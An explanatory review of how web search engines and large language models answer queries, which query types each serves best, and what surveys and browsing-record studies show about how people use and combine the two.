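# Web search engines and large language models: which queries each serves best, and whether combining them helps

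## How do a search engine and a language model each answer a question?

A web search engine finds pages that match a query and returns links to them in ranked order. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes an answer word by word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with an LLM. Search engines have been the usual way to look things up online since the 1990s. Chatbots became a widespread alternative after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the two kinds of tool have since partly merged. Google now shows a written summary above its links for many queries, and ChatGPT can search the web before it replies. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) report in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume in November 2026 at a fifth of Google's.

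### How a search engine produces a list of links

A conventional search engine, meaning one that returns a ranked list of links with no generated answer, starts work before anyone types a query. No central register of web pages exists, so the engine has to discover them. Google explains in a guide for website owners that it does this mostly by following links from pages it has already visited. Programs called crawlers download text, images and video from billions of pages, but they miss some because site owners block them or the pages require a login. The engine then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the result in its index. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items, according to the company's separate guide to its ranking systems. The engine searches its index rather than the live web, so it can return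 only what its crawlers have already fetched.

The engine must then rank the matching pages, and the older method compares the words in the query with those on each page. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) gives the standard account of BM25, the best-known formula of this kind. BM25 adds up a weight for every query word that a page contains. Words that few pages use get more weight, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and an adjustment keeps long pages from ranking higher just for being long. Google's traditional ranking was in this style, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust litigation over Google Search.

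Word matching works well for surnames, product codes and exact phrases, but it fails when the page and the query use different words. For example, a search for "heart attack" does not match a page that uses only "myocardial infarction". Matching by meaning helps with this problem. A neural network converts the query and every page into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the engine ranks pages by how close their numbers are to the query's. This method is less precise. It can treat Apple the company and apple the fruit as nearly the same thing, an example from *CeQe* (2026), a paper on combining the two methods. Google's version, RankEmbed, is extremely fast and does well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit. Because each method finds pages that the other misses, engineers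 now routinely run both and merge the results, according to *Hierarchical BM25* (2026), a paper on searching a billion documents.

Text matching supplies only part of a page's score. Google combines more than 100 signals, including links from other pages and the number of earlier users who clicked on the page for the same query. These signals measure relevance and reputation, neither of which guarantees that a page is true. The exhibit mentions reports that Google once returned a Holocaust denier as the top link for the query "did the Holocaust occur", and then changed its systems to put reliable results first.

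A search engine usually returns a list of about ten links, each with a title and a short excerpt. The user has to choose among them, open pages, read them and decide which to believe, and many users do little of this. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people often did not go past the first ten results, or even the first three.

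### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM is trained on enormous amounts of text. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. To answer a question, it generates a likely next word, adds that word to the text, and repeats. It has no index of pages, so a model alone, meaning an LLM answering with web search switched off, has only its parameters and the user's message to work from.

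A language model trained to predict the next word learns the regular patterns in text, so it rarely misspells words and usually reproduces facts that thousands of pages repeat. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers argue that models are less reliable on facts that are both arbitrary and rare. No pattern in language predicts the birthday of someone the training text barely mentions, yet the model can still give a date in a fluent, confident answer. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the team, it gave three different titles, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

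Developers' own tests have made the problem worse, because a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its small 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with web search off. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was similar, but the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, a difference that matters to a person who will act on the answer.

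A language model's training text also stops at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. The cutoff is June 2026 for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released on September 1, 2026, and April 30, 2026 for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that its models may lack accurate information about anything later. The gap between the cutoff and the present grows while a model stays in service. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its newest training text will be more than a year old.

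A language model on its own cannot identify its sources, because its parameters don't record which page contributed which fact. If a user asks for a reference, the model generates one the same way it generates any other text, so the reference may not exist.

An LLM can use far more context than a conventional search engine can. GPT-6 Astra accepts 1,050,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, the length of several books, so a user can paste in a whole contract and ask about one clause. The input also includes the conversation so far. *A Survey of Conversational Search* (Mo, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks "What is information retrieval" and then types "Tell me some of its famous scholars". A conventional engine processes the second message without the earlier message that shows what "its" refers to, and returns irrelevant pages. A conversational system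 processes both messages together and names scholars of information retrieval.

### What queries ask for

How much these differences matter depends on the type of query. *A taxonomy of web search* (Andrei Broder, 2002) divides queries into three types that researchers still use. In an informational query, such as "Scoville heat units", the user wants information they expect to read on one or more pages. In a navigational query, such as "Greyhound Bus", the user wants to reach a particular site. In a transactional query, the user wants to reach a site to do something there, such as shop or download a file.

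Broder measured the mix of query types on AltaVista, then a leading search engine. A pop-up survey in 2001 drew 3,190 valid responses, and about 10% of the people who saw it replied. Based on those responses, 24.5% of queries were navigational, and Broder estimated that 36% were transactional and 39% informational. Of 400 queries that Broder inspected in the engine's log, 20% were navigational, 30% transactional and 48% informational. These shares are too old to describe searching today, but Broder's warning that inferring intent from the words of a query is "usually a wild guess" is still relevant. "National car rental" could come from someone who wants the company's home page or from someone comparing prices, and any study that sorts queries into types depends on many such guesses.

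A navigational query usually has one right result, a link, so a written paragraph adds little. A transactional query ends on a website whichever tool the user starts with, unless the tool can carry out the transaction itself. Shi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to current tools, arguing that a written answer can replace a calculation or product information, but not a video or a discussion that exists on only one site. The two tools compete mainly over informational queries, which vary widely.

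Some queries have answers that change. Google gives the example of "earthquake", which ordinarily brings up material on preparation but should bring up news if one has just happened. An LLM alone cannot report the new earthquake, though it may answer well on preparation. Queries also differ in how well known the answer is. The capital of France appears many times in an LLM's training text, while the opening date of a village museum may appear once or never. A search engine can find that date if the museum has a web page. Search engines work well with a few keywords, but a long paragraph describing someone's circumstances may match no single page and still be a usable question for an LLM.

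The remaining feature is how many sources the answer needs. One page can explain what a Scoville unit is. To compare three mortgage offers or weigh the evidence on a diet, a conventional search user has to read and reconcile several pages. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, recommends the company's chatbot-like AI Mode for questions that previously took several searches.

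### Four arrangements

Studies of search engines and large language models (LLMs) compare four arrangements: conventional search, a model alone, a generated summary above the links, and a chatbot that can search. The last two are forms of AI search, in which a system retrieves web pages and an LLM writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's 2026 guide to AI features, shows how the four arrangements differ. The query is informational, its answer is well known and fairly stable, and good advice draws on several sources.

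A conventional search engine returns ten or so links, perhaps to a gardening magazine, a shop that sells herbicide and a forum thread. The shop has a reason to recommend herbicide, and the user can see that it is a shop. The user has to work out from the pages they open whether to spray, dig or reseed.

A language model without web search immediately answers a question about lawn weeds with a few paragraphs on mowing height, hand weeding, herbicides and reseeding. If the user adds that the lawn is shady and that a dog plays on it, the model adjusts its advice. The answer includes no links, and it will not reflect a herbicide ban issued after the model's training cutoff.

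An AI Overview is a generated summary that Google shows above its list of links, but only when its systems determine that it adds something. For the lawn question, Google's software may first split the query into several, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". It then fetches pages for each from the ordinary search index and writes a summary with links to them. Kirsten and colleagues sent 4,606 queries to Google in September 2025, and 65% of them returned an AI Overview from a US location. On average, 53% of the websites behind an Overview were absent from the top ten links for the same query.

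One advantage of a list is that it can leave a question open. Kirsten and colleagues also pooled the topics found by all the engines and measured what share each engine covered. On the queries where the engines agreed least, the ordinary links covered 60% of the topics, compared with 51% for AI Overviews. Individual AI systems sometimes missed a meaning of an ambiguous query, such as a name that several people share.

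A chatbot that can search is the hardest arrangement to describe because it searches for some requests and not others. For the lawn query, it might fetch pages and cite them, or answer as a model alone would. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, GPT-4o (a 2024 model from OpenAI) with optional search consulted an average of 0.4 web pages per query. It almost never searched except on questions about shopping and recent US executive orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model that also had the option, searched more than 99.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues note that OpenAI's figures for November 2026 still separate requests that trigger a web search from those that ChatGPT answers without one, such as defining a term. A result about "ChatGPT" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version and whether it searched.

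### Two claims inside "complementary"

People often call search engines and LLMs complementary. The word can mean two things, and either can be true without the other. It can mean that each tool is better for some types of query, so choosing the right tool for each query beats using either one for everything. It can also mean that a system combining the two beats the better of them on the same queries.

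An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose people ask two types of query equally often, and that a search engine is "right" when a person who uses its links ends up with the correct answer.

| | Search engine | Model alone | Better tool for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query type | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Second query type | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 75% | 85% |

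Someone who always uses the model is right 75% of the time, and someone who always searches is right 70% of the time. Someone who searches for the first type of query and asks the model for the second is right 85% of the time, which is ten points better than always using the model and doesn't require a combined system. However, they must recognise which type of query they have, which Broder's warning suggests is not always easy.

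A combined system that is right 82% of the time on both types would beat the search engine's average by 12 points and the model's by 7, so it would look like a clear success in a study that reported only averages. But it would do 8 points worse than plain search on the first type and 2 points better than the model on the second. A user who already chose the better tool for each type would lose 3 points overall by switching to it.

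A larger gain is possible in principle because the tools may fail on different questions. If their errors on the second type of query were independent, both would be wrong on 10% of them (half of the model's 20%), so a system that always kept the right answer when either tool had one would be right on 90%. A real system can't always tell which answer is right. It may replace a correct answer from the model with a mistake from a bad web page, in which case combining makes things worse.

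## Which tool do people say they prefer, and for which questions?

In the invented example, people did best by choosing the better tool for each type of query. Whether they would do that in practice depends partly on what they think each tool is good for. In surveys and interviews, most respondents say they would look up a fact with a search engine. This finding is usually paired with the claim that people prefer an LLM for complex questions, but there is much less evidence for that claim.

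### The survey that later papers cite

Researchers often trace both claims to one small survey. Caramancion (2024), in *Large Language Models vs. Search Engines*, asked 100 internet users from across the United States whether they would prefer a traditional search engine or an LLM in each of 20 situations. These included finding COVID-19 safety guidelines, looking up historical weather data, learning a language and getting a complex idea explained in layman's terms. Participants did not carry out any of the searches.

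In Caramancion's survey, participants clearly preferred search engines for factual questions. In scenarios such as those about COVID-19 and the weather, search engines often received more than 70% of the votes. Results for the other scenarios were much closer. Caramancion writes in the abstract that participants more often preferred LLMs for tasks that need nuanced understanding and language processing, but later describes the language-learning and plain-explanation scenarios as a "close-to-even split". Some scenarios about scientific concepts and cultural impacts were also nearly even, and Caramancion refers to the "overall dominance of search engines". The survey therefore supports a strong preference for search on facts and no clear preference on complex questions.

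The sample is also too small to settle a close result. Even if the 100 people were a random sample, the margin of error on an even split would be about ten percentage points either way. A share above 70% falls well outside that margin, but a 55 to 45 result falls within it. Caramancion ran no statistical tests and lists this as a limitation, along with the small sample, the reliance on self-reports and the restriction to one country.

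The survey's participants were also judging the chatbots of 2023, and the paper does not specify a model or whether it could search the web. Only 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so some of Caramancion's participants may have been comparing a search engine they used every day with a chatbot they had only heard about.

Two later papers repeat the finding without mentioning the near-even split or the sample of 100. Sayeedi, Haque and colleagues write in *Rethinking Search* (2025) that Caramancion's users preferred LLMs for "creative or complex tasks". They also cite the survey as evidence that students tend to use LLMs for explanation and drafting and search engines for checking facts, although it was not a survey of students and did not record behaviour. Rahman, Hossen and colleagues widen the claim further in *Search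 in Transition* (2026), to "complex, generative, or creative tasks".

Sayeedi and colleagues surveyed 109 university students in Bangladesh, 72 of whom studied computer science and engineering. The students rated "GPT-based" tools, with no version given, above search engines on every measure. On a scale from 0 to 4, ease of use averaged 2.74 for LLMs and 2.10 for search engines, and satisfaction with accuracy averaged 2.47 and 1.99. Yet in written answers and in interviews with 12 students, they described using GPT to summarise, explain and draft, and Google to check facts and compare sources. One student said, "Sometimes GPT gives an answer that sounds right but isn't actually correct". An overall rating is therefore a poor guide to which tool people prefer for a particular type of question.

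Rahman and colleagues surveyed 140 students and interviewed 20, mostly from the same university, about preparing for English tests, and reached much the same conclusions. Their questionnaire was nearly identical, and both papers report the same test statistics for ease of use (17.04) and for the link between preference and students' backgrounds (2.01). Separate samples would rarely produce such matches, so the second paper adds little independent evidence.

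### What larger surveys found

Surveys that represent a whole population are a better guide, although they usually ask about subjects such as news and health rather than about simple and complex questions. St. Aubin (2026), in *Where do Americans turn first for information about breaking news?*, reports a Pew survey of 3,560 US adults from December 2025. For breaking news, 28% turned first to a search engine and 1% to an AI chatbot. Among adults under 30, the figures were 41% and 2%. Although few young adults turned to a chatbot first for breaking news, at least half of those aged 18 to 29 had used AI to search for information, according to a July 2025 poll described in AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption*.

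In August 2026, 15% of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Only 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

Many people are willing to ask a chatbot even about their health, where a mistake can be serious. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some, particularly younger adults, had trouble affording or getting health care. A KFF study from June 2026, summarised in KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024. Of these users, 56% were confident that they could tell true health information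 from false. The polls measured use, so they don't show that people prefer chatbots to search engines for health questions.

YouGov, a polling company, asked people more directly which tool they choose for a given task. EMARKETER's *AI search carves out a niche for direct answers* gives its results for the United States, and STM Agency's *What YouGov's Search and AI Report 2026 tells us about online discovery* gives those for Britain. Gracenote, a media data company, gave similar choices to Americans aged 15 to 28 who already use chatbots, according to EMARKETER's *Gen Z turns to AI for depth*. The table shows these answers alongside Pew's.

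| What the person wants | Who answered | Search engine | AI chatbot or assistant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More information on breaking news | US adults | 28% | 1% | St. Aubin |
| An answer to a specific question | US online searchers | 69% | 16% | EMARKETER |
| An answer to a specific question | British online searchers | 67% | 21% | STM Agency |
| A trustworthy answer | US chatbot users aged 15 to 28 | 57% | 24% | EMARKETER |
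| A direct answer | US chatbot users aged 15 to 28 | 33% | 54% | EMARKETER |

Search engines lead by a wide margin on specific questions, which fits the stronger half of Caramancion's result. The other half fits less well, because 56% of British searchers still started with a search engine for how-to and troubleshooting queries, which often need an explanation. That is 11 points lower than for specific questions, but both video sites and AI assistants compete for these queries.

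People who use AI don't reserve it for complex questions. YouGov found that 63% of Americans who search with AI typically use it to answer a question directly, while 29% use it to compare options and 22% use it for planning or recommendations. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 53% of users were likely to choose a chatbot over a search engine to make sense of a complex topic, compared with 45% for a quick factual question.

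The Bain and Gracenote figures deserve less weight than Pew's because they come from commercial surveys, and Gracenote questioned only people who already use chatbots. The young people in Gracenote's survey wanted different tools for a "trustworthy" answer and a "direct" one, and people can want either kind of answer to the same question. Their choice may depend as much on how serious a mistake would be as on how complex the question is. For example, someone looking up a mountain's height to settle a bet may want a quick answer, while someone planning to climb it wants to be sure.

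### The reasons people give

Nielsen Norman Group, a user-experience research firm, observed people choosing between chatbots and traditional search for real tasks. In *Users Prefer GenAI for Exploration and Synthesis, Traditional Search for Accuracy-Critical Tasks*, Brown and Rosala report that participants chose search mainly for accuracy and control, when they needed accurate facts and sources they trusted. They chose chatbots when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted, had several requirements to meet, or needed to combine information from many places. The published summary gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how common each pattern was. The study has an advantage over Caramancion's survey because its participants had real tasks to do.

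Vague ideas suit a chatbot because a search engine needs keywords, which a newcomer to a subject may not know. According to Newsly's *GenAI for Complex Questions, Search for Critical Facts* (2026), a repost of the group's article, some participants gave a chatbot a loose description and let it suggest directions.

Questions that depend on many personal circumstances create a similar problem. In *Push me, pull you*, Shah, Makri and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people who used LLMs to find information, mainly ChatGPT in the cases they describe. They interviewed seven about a memorable past use and observed 13 as they asked about controversial topics. One participant, a mother who had not been pregnant, wanted to know the options for breastfeeding at a certain age and with certain illnesses, but could not put this into a workable Google query. Another, on a US student visa, wanted to pay for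 education from an Indian bank account using cryptocurrency, and found no credible page that covered the exact situation. ChatGPT gave both an answer about their own case.

People also value being able to ask follow-up questions. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, 42% of those who use chatbots for news named this as a key benefit, according to Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. A participant in Shah and colleagues' study liked being able to ask for clarification and "dig down quite deep". Several other participants wanted to avoid reading and reconciling contradictory pages.

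People give trust as a reason for choosing either search engines or LLMs. The students in Bangladesh trusted Google for checking facts because it let them see what different sources said. Some of Shah's participants turned to LLMs because they thought that websites and social media were partisan or alarmist and that a chatbot was neutral. One, who had asked whether raising interest rates cures inflation, felt less need to check the chatbot's credentials than those of a news feed. But all the participants who asked about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians thought the LLM was biased, whichever side they favoured.

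Another participant, who had asked about glaucoma, checked the answers less carefully when the chatbot sounded sure. This is risky because AI systems often sound certain when wrong and tentative when right, according to research from the Tow Center, a journalism research group, described in Columbia Journalism Review. Shah and colleagues wanted to learn why people choose LLMs, and they recruited 12 of their 20 participants through their own networks. The interviews therefore explain that choice well but can't show how many people share these reasons.

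Larger surveys suggest that fewer people trust chatbots than the interviews might imply. According to Reuters Institute figures in Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, 20% of people across the countries surveyed trusted answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trusted the news in general. In Britain, 6% trusted chatbot answers. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, respondents who trusted AI answers cited speed, convenience and the amount of information AI draws together, but many said they checked the answers elsewhere, especially on health and politics.

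Some of the preference for search is habit. In Gracenote's survey, 54% of young chatbot users preferred search for its familiarity and 27% preferred AI. In an earlier Nielsen Norman Group study, Moran, Rosala and Brown (2025) asked people to bring their own research tasks to a virtual lab and found that many started with Google by default. According to Search Engine Land's summary, those who tried Gemini or ChatGPT on complex tasks found them faster and more useful, but no participant relied on AI alone. Preferences that come from habit could change quickly once people try the alternative.

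Most of these surveys come from countries where people are unusually wary of AI. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports Reuters Institute data in which trusting chatbots for news correlates strongly across countries with using them for it (R² = 0.81). Nigeria, Kenya and India rank high on both, and Britain, Germany and the United States rank low. The correlation doesn't show whether trust leads to use or the reverse. YouGov found a similar spread across 19 markets. According to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% of Americans Trust AI Search*, 48% of Americans use AI-assisted search, the lowest share of any market, compared with 89% in India. Surveys of Americans and Britons may therefore overstate how strongly people elsewhere prefer a search engine.

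### What has changed since 2023

Far more people have now used both tools. The share of US adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, according to the Pew report, though the question's wording changed slightly in 2026. Pew also found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common use it asked about.

It is harder to tell whether preferences by query type have changed, because none of the newer surveys repeated Caramancion's scenarios. Search engines still lead on specific questions, with about two thirds of searchers in YouGov's 2026 results and often more than 70% in Caramancion's. The two figures are not directly comparable because YouGov's respondents could also choose other platforms, such as video sites. The Bain and YouGov results suggest that people who use chatbots now take quick factual questions to them as well as complex ones.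 If so, the preference for search engines is weakening on quick factual questions, where it was strongest, but the evidence for this is commercial and second-hand.

The meaning of the survey answers has changed more clearly. A participant who chose "search engine" in 2023 was mostly choosing a list of links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of US adults in August 2026 said they saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, people may be noticing them more, or both. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read the summaries. Someone who says they prefer a search engine for facts may therefore be getting those facts from an LLM.

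## Which tool do people use when they have both?

Unlike surveys, browsing records show what people actually do rather than what they think they do. Three research teams have used these records to follow Americans before and after they started using a chatbot. New chatbot users keep using search engines. For the first few weeks they search about as much as before, or somewhat more, but after several months they search noticeably less.

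### Searching before and after people adopt a chatbot

All three teams used data from Comscore, a measurement company that records which web addresses its panel members' computers load. The records show that someone opened ChatGPT, but not what they asked it. The teams also defined adoption the same way, as the first of three consecutive weeks in which a person used a chatbot. This leaves out people who try a chatbot once and lose interest.

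Each team compared new chatbot adopters with people who had not yet adopted one but later did, because a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the chatbot's effect with everything else that changes over a year, such as holidays. If both groups search less in July, that drop cancels out.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 people who started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. These users' traditional searches eventually fell by more than 20%, and the researchers found no sign that chatbots led people to search more. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, found nearly the opposite among 4,394 people who adopted LLMs between August 2023 and January 2024. These people searched more around the time of adoption and went on to visit a wider range of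 websites. The researchers concluded that LLMs can complement search.

The two studies covered different lengths of time, which explains much of the disagreement. Gholami and colleagues reported on the first 12 weeks after adoption, while Padilla and colleagues found a fall that began around week 20. Shi and colleagues found both stages in the same households, using US desktop records from October 2024 to July 2025.

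| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2,041 people | 4,394 people | 1,008 households |
| Period of adoption | Dec 2022 to Dec 2023 | Aug 2023 to Jan 2024 | Oct 2024 to Jul 2025 |
| Searches in the first weeks | Little change | Brief rise, then a gradual decline | Up by about 25% |
| Searches from about week 20 | Down by more than 20% | Not covered | Down by about 39% |

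Shi and colleagues drew their ChatGPT adopters from a panel of 45,386 households that stayed active in every month of the study. Before adopting ChatGPT, the adopters made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo combined. In the first four weeks after adoption, they made about 9 more searches a week than expected from the comparison households. They made about 6 fewer a week in weeks 4 to 19 and about 14 fewer in weeks 20 to 30, when they were still making about three searches a day.

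The early rise may partly come from the definition of adoption, because a person who uses a chatbot on a desktop computer for three weeks running has to be at the computer in all three. Padilla and colleagues found a small rise in visits to email, shopping and news sites in those same weeks, and adjusted their findings on search for it. A household just back from holiday would show the same pattern.

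The chatbots in the earlier data also worked differently, since nearly all those available in 2023 answered from their training alone. The fall in searches that Padilla and colleagues found therefore came mostly from people replacing searches with a model alone. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply while navigational searches held steady, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, an account of the study from one of the universities involved.

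### Did the chatbot cause the fall?

These comparisons can't show whether chatbots caused people to search less, because people choose when to adopt one. For example, someone who starts looking for a job may search more and also try ChatGPT for help with applications. Five months later they have a job and search less, as they would have without ChatGPT. People who have not yet adopted a chatbot are a poor comparison group, because many of them have not started a similar project.

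Shi and colleagues studied the staged release of ChatGPT Search, which lets ChatGPT retrieve web pages, because users did not choose its timing. OpenAI released the feature to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to logged-in free users on December 16, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025. The last release gave search to 945 households in the panel that were already using ChatGPT without an account. The researchers compared them with 429 households that had used Google's Gemini chatbot but not ChatGPT, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed over the next 25 weeks.

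ChatGPT use rose after February 5, but conventional searching showed no detectable overall change. The estimated change was 0.00 searches a week, with a margin of error of nearly four either way, so a modest fall or rise remains possible.

The average combined different results for light and heavy searchers. Shi and colleagues split the households at 18.5 searches a week. Those below that level cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%. Those above it made an estimated 2.9 more searches a week, but the estimate was too imprecise to show a real change. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.038).

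This is better evidence of cause than the adoption figures, but the difference appears only when researchers split the sample, so it is less secure than one across the whole sample. The lighter searchers also gained only about 0.11 recorded ChatGPT sessions a week, or one extra session every nine weeks, which could hardly replace 3.7 searches every week. The most likely explanation is that the records miss a lot of use. They include conversations without an account from only 348 households in the entire panel, fewer than the 945 households in this group.

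Shi and colleagues also checked whether the search feature made people switch sooner. They compared 642 households that adopted ChatGPT on or after February 5 with 366 that adopted earlier. In weeks 4 to 19 after adoption, the later group was making about 15 fewer searches a week, while the earlier group had hardly changed. This fits the idea that a chatbot replaces a search engine faster when it can search the web. However, the two groups' search use was already trending differently before they adopted ChatGPT, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

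### Why some searches are easier to replace

Shi and colleagues suggest that light and heavy searchers use search engines for different things. Lighter searchers may more often want something an answer can supply, such as a calculation, while heavier searchers may more often want a particular site, such as YouTube. If so, access to ChatGPT Search would reduce searching mainly among lighter searchers.

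The records give this idea some support. Before February 2025, the lighter searchers' clicks from search engines went to online tools more often than the heavier searchers' clicks (by 4.5 percentage points) and to social media less often (by 9.8 points). After February, visits from search engines to online tools fell by about 46% across all 945 households, and visits to consumer brands' websites fell by about 27%. Visits to social media did not change detectably.

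The 46% and 27% falls are statistically significant only at the loose 10% level, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero when they used a different estimation method. Padilla and colleagues, who studied different people in an earlier period, provide steadier support. In their data, question searches fell but navigational searches did not, as one would expect if a chatbot can answer a question but can't replace a website.

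### Using both in one sitting

People who search less over the year can still use both a search engine and an LLM on the same day. Gholami and colleagues studied this in a separate group of 308 American Chrome users, recruited from May 2025 mainly through Facebook advertisements. Participants installed software that recorded which pages they visited and what was on them, including their chatbot conversations. About six in ten used an LLM, most often ChatGPT.

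The researchers divided each person's browsing into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes of inactivity. About 8% of LLM users' sessions included an LLM, and most of those also included a search engine. Sessions with both tools were the longest. LLM users visited an average of 20.8 different sites in these sessions, compared with 17.1 in sessions with search alone and about 6 in sessions with an LLM alone.

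The sessions behind these figures are too long to support Gholami and colleagues' suggestion that people combine the tools on hard tasks. The median session with search alone lasted nearly two hours, long enough for someone to look up a train time and later ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula. The longer a session lasts, the more likely it is to include both tools by chance. When the researchers compared sessions of similar length by the same person, the gap between mixed and search-only sessions shrank from 3.7 sites to a little over 2.

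In sessions where people used both tools, they sometimes switched from one to the other and did not go back. Of these final switches, 60% went from a search engine to an LLM. The other 40% went from an LLM to a search engine, perhaps to check the LLM's answer or to find the page it described.

The same researchers found that people searched more in weeks when they used LLMs more. A person made about 6.6 more search visits in a week with one LLM visit than in a week with none, probably because they had more to find out that week. This is compatible with a long-run decline in search, since someone who searches less than they did last year can still search more in weeks when they have more to find out.

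### What people ask each tool

Some studies examine the requests themselves, not just web addresses. Gholami and colleagues sorted their participants' LLM conversations using an extended version of Broder's categories. They found that 66.7% were informational, 32.2% asked the model to create something, such as an email or some code, and 3.2% were transactional. Among the informational requests, about 60% asked for an explanation, 24% for a summary, and only 4.3% for a simple fact.

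The last figure is surprising because many users in the Bain survey said they would take quick factual questions to a chatbot. Either people do this less than they say, or the method undercounts it. Gholami and colleagues sorted the requests with a small language model and keyword lists, and a question that begins with "what is" can ask for either a fact or an explanation. The split between the two is therefore rough, but the error would have to be large for facts to be the main use.

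*The Use of Generative Search Engines for Knowledge Work and Complex Tasks*, by Suri, Counts and colleagues, compares requests to Bing Copilot, an early form of AI search then also known as Bing Chat, with requests to the ordinary Bing search engine. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft, which makes both products. People used Copilot more for knowledge work and for tasks that demand more complex thinking. This is behavioural evidence that people take harder questions to an LLM, a claim that Caramancion's survey supported only weakly. But early users of a new AI product may differ from ordinary Bing users, so the comparison doesn't show that the same person sends easy questions to one tool and hard ones to the other.

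OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT covers far more use than either of these. Its researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, according to Tech Digest. Information-seeking rose from 14% of conversations in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025. Together with practical guidance and writing, it made up 77% of use. Gholami and colleagues found a much higher informational share, two thirds, but their category includes explanations, summaries and advice, while OpenAI counted practical guidance separately.

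Shi and colleagues could not see what people asked, so they looked at the websites people visited within 15 minutes of using each tool. People visited reference sites around ChatGPT sessions more often than around Google searches, by 9.0 percentage points, and online tools more often by 4.3 points. They visited news, gaming and adult sites more often around Google searches. This matches the surveys in which almost nobody turned to a chatbot first for news.

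### How often each tool leads to a website

In Shi and colleagues' records, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries.

The two percentages have different units. A Google query is one search, so rephrasing a search counts as a new query. A ChatGPT session is one conversation, which may contain a dozen questions, and a new session starts if the person returns after more than an hour. If each question worked like a search, a session would have more chances than a single query to produce a visit, and the gap between the percentages would understate the difference between the tools. In July 2025, the one month when the records captured messages well, a referral followed only 1.3% of messages from logged-in users.

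The comparison is also unfair to ChatGPT because many conversations have nothing to do with finding a page. Someone who asks for help rewording an email has no reason to click on anything, and ChatGPT may not have searched the web. A fairer test would compare only requests for information. The researchers could not do this, but when they compared the two tools within the same household and during similar surrounding browsing, the gap stayed at around 30 percentage points.

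Shi and colleagues also report that 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months, compared with 9.6% for Google. Most of that difference comes from how rarely the households used ChatGPT on a desktop computer. They averaged about 7 ChatGPT sessions each, while households that used Google averaged more than 200 Google queries. If 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions lead to a referral, about two thirds of households with 7 sessions would have none by chance.

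People clicked through from ChatGPT more often when they were doing technical or academic work. The rate was 13.6% in sessions surrounded by visits to software developer sites and 12.9% in sessions surrounded by visits to academic sites. Reference sites' share of referrals was 13.1 percentage points higher from ChatGPT than from Google, while social media's share was 15.7 points lower.

Gholami and colleagues found that 69.9% of LLM requests, and 63.6% of the same people's searches, were followed within five minutes by a visit to another website. They counted any visit, whether or not the person had clicked a link in the answer, so opening email after asking ChatGPT a question counts. Chatbot users therefore tend to leave the chatbot soon after a request, but the low referral rate shows that they seldom leave through its links.

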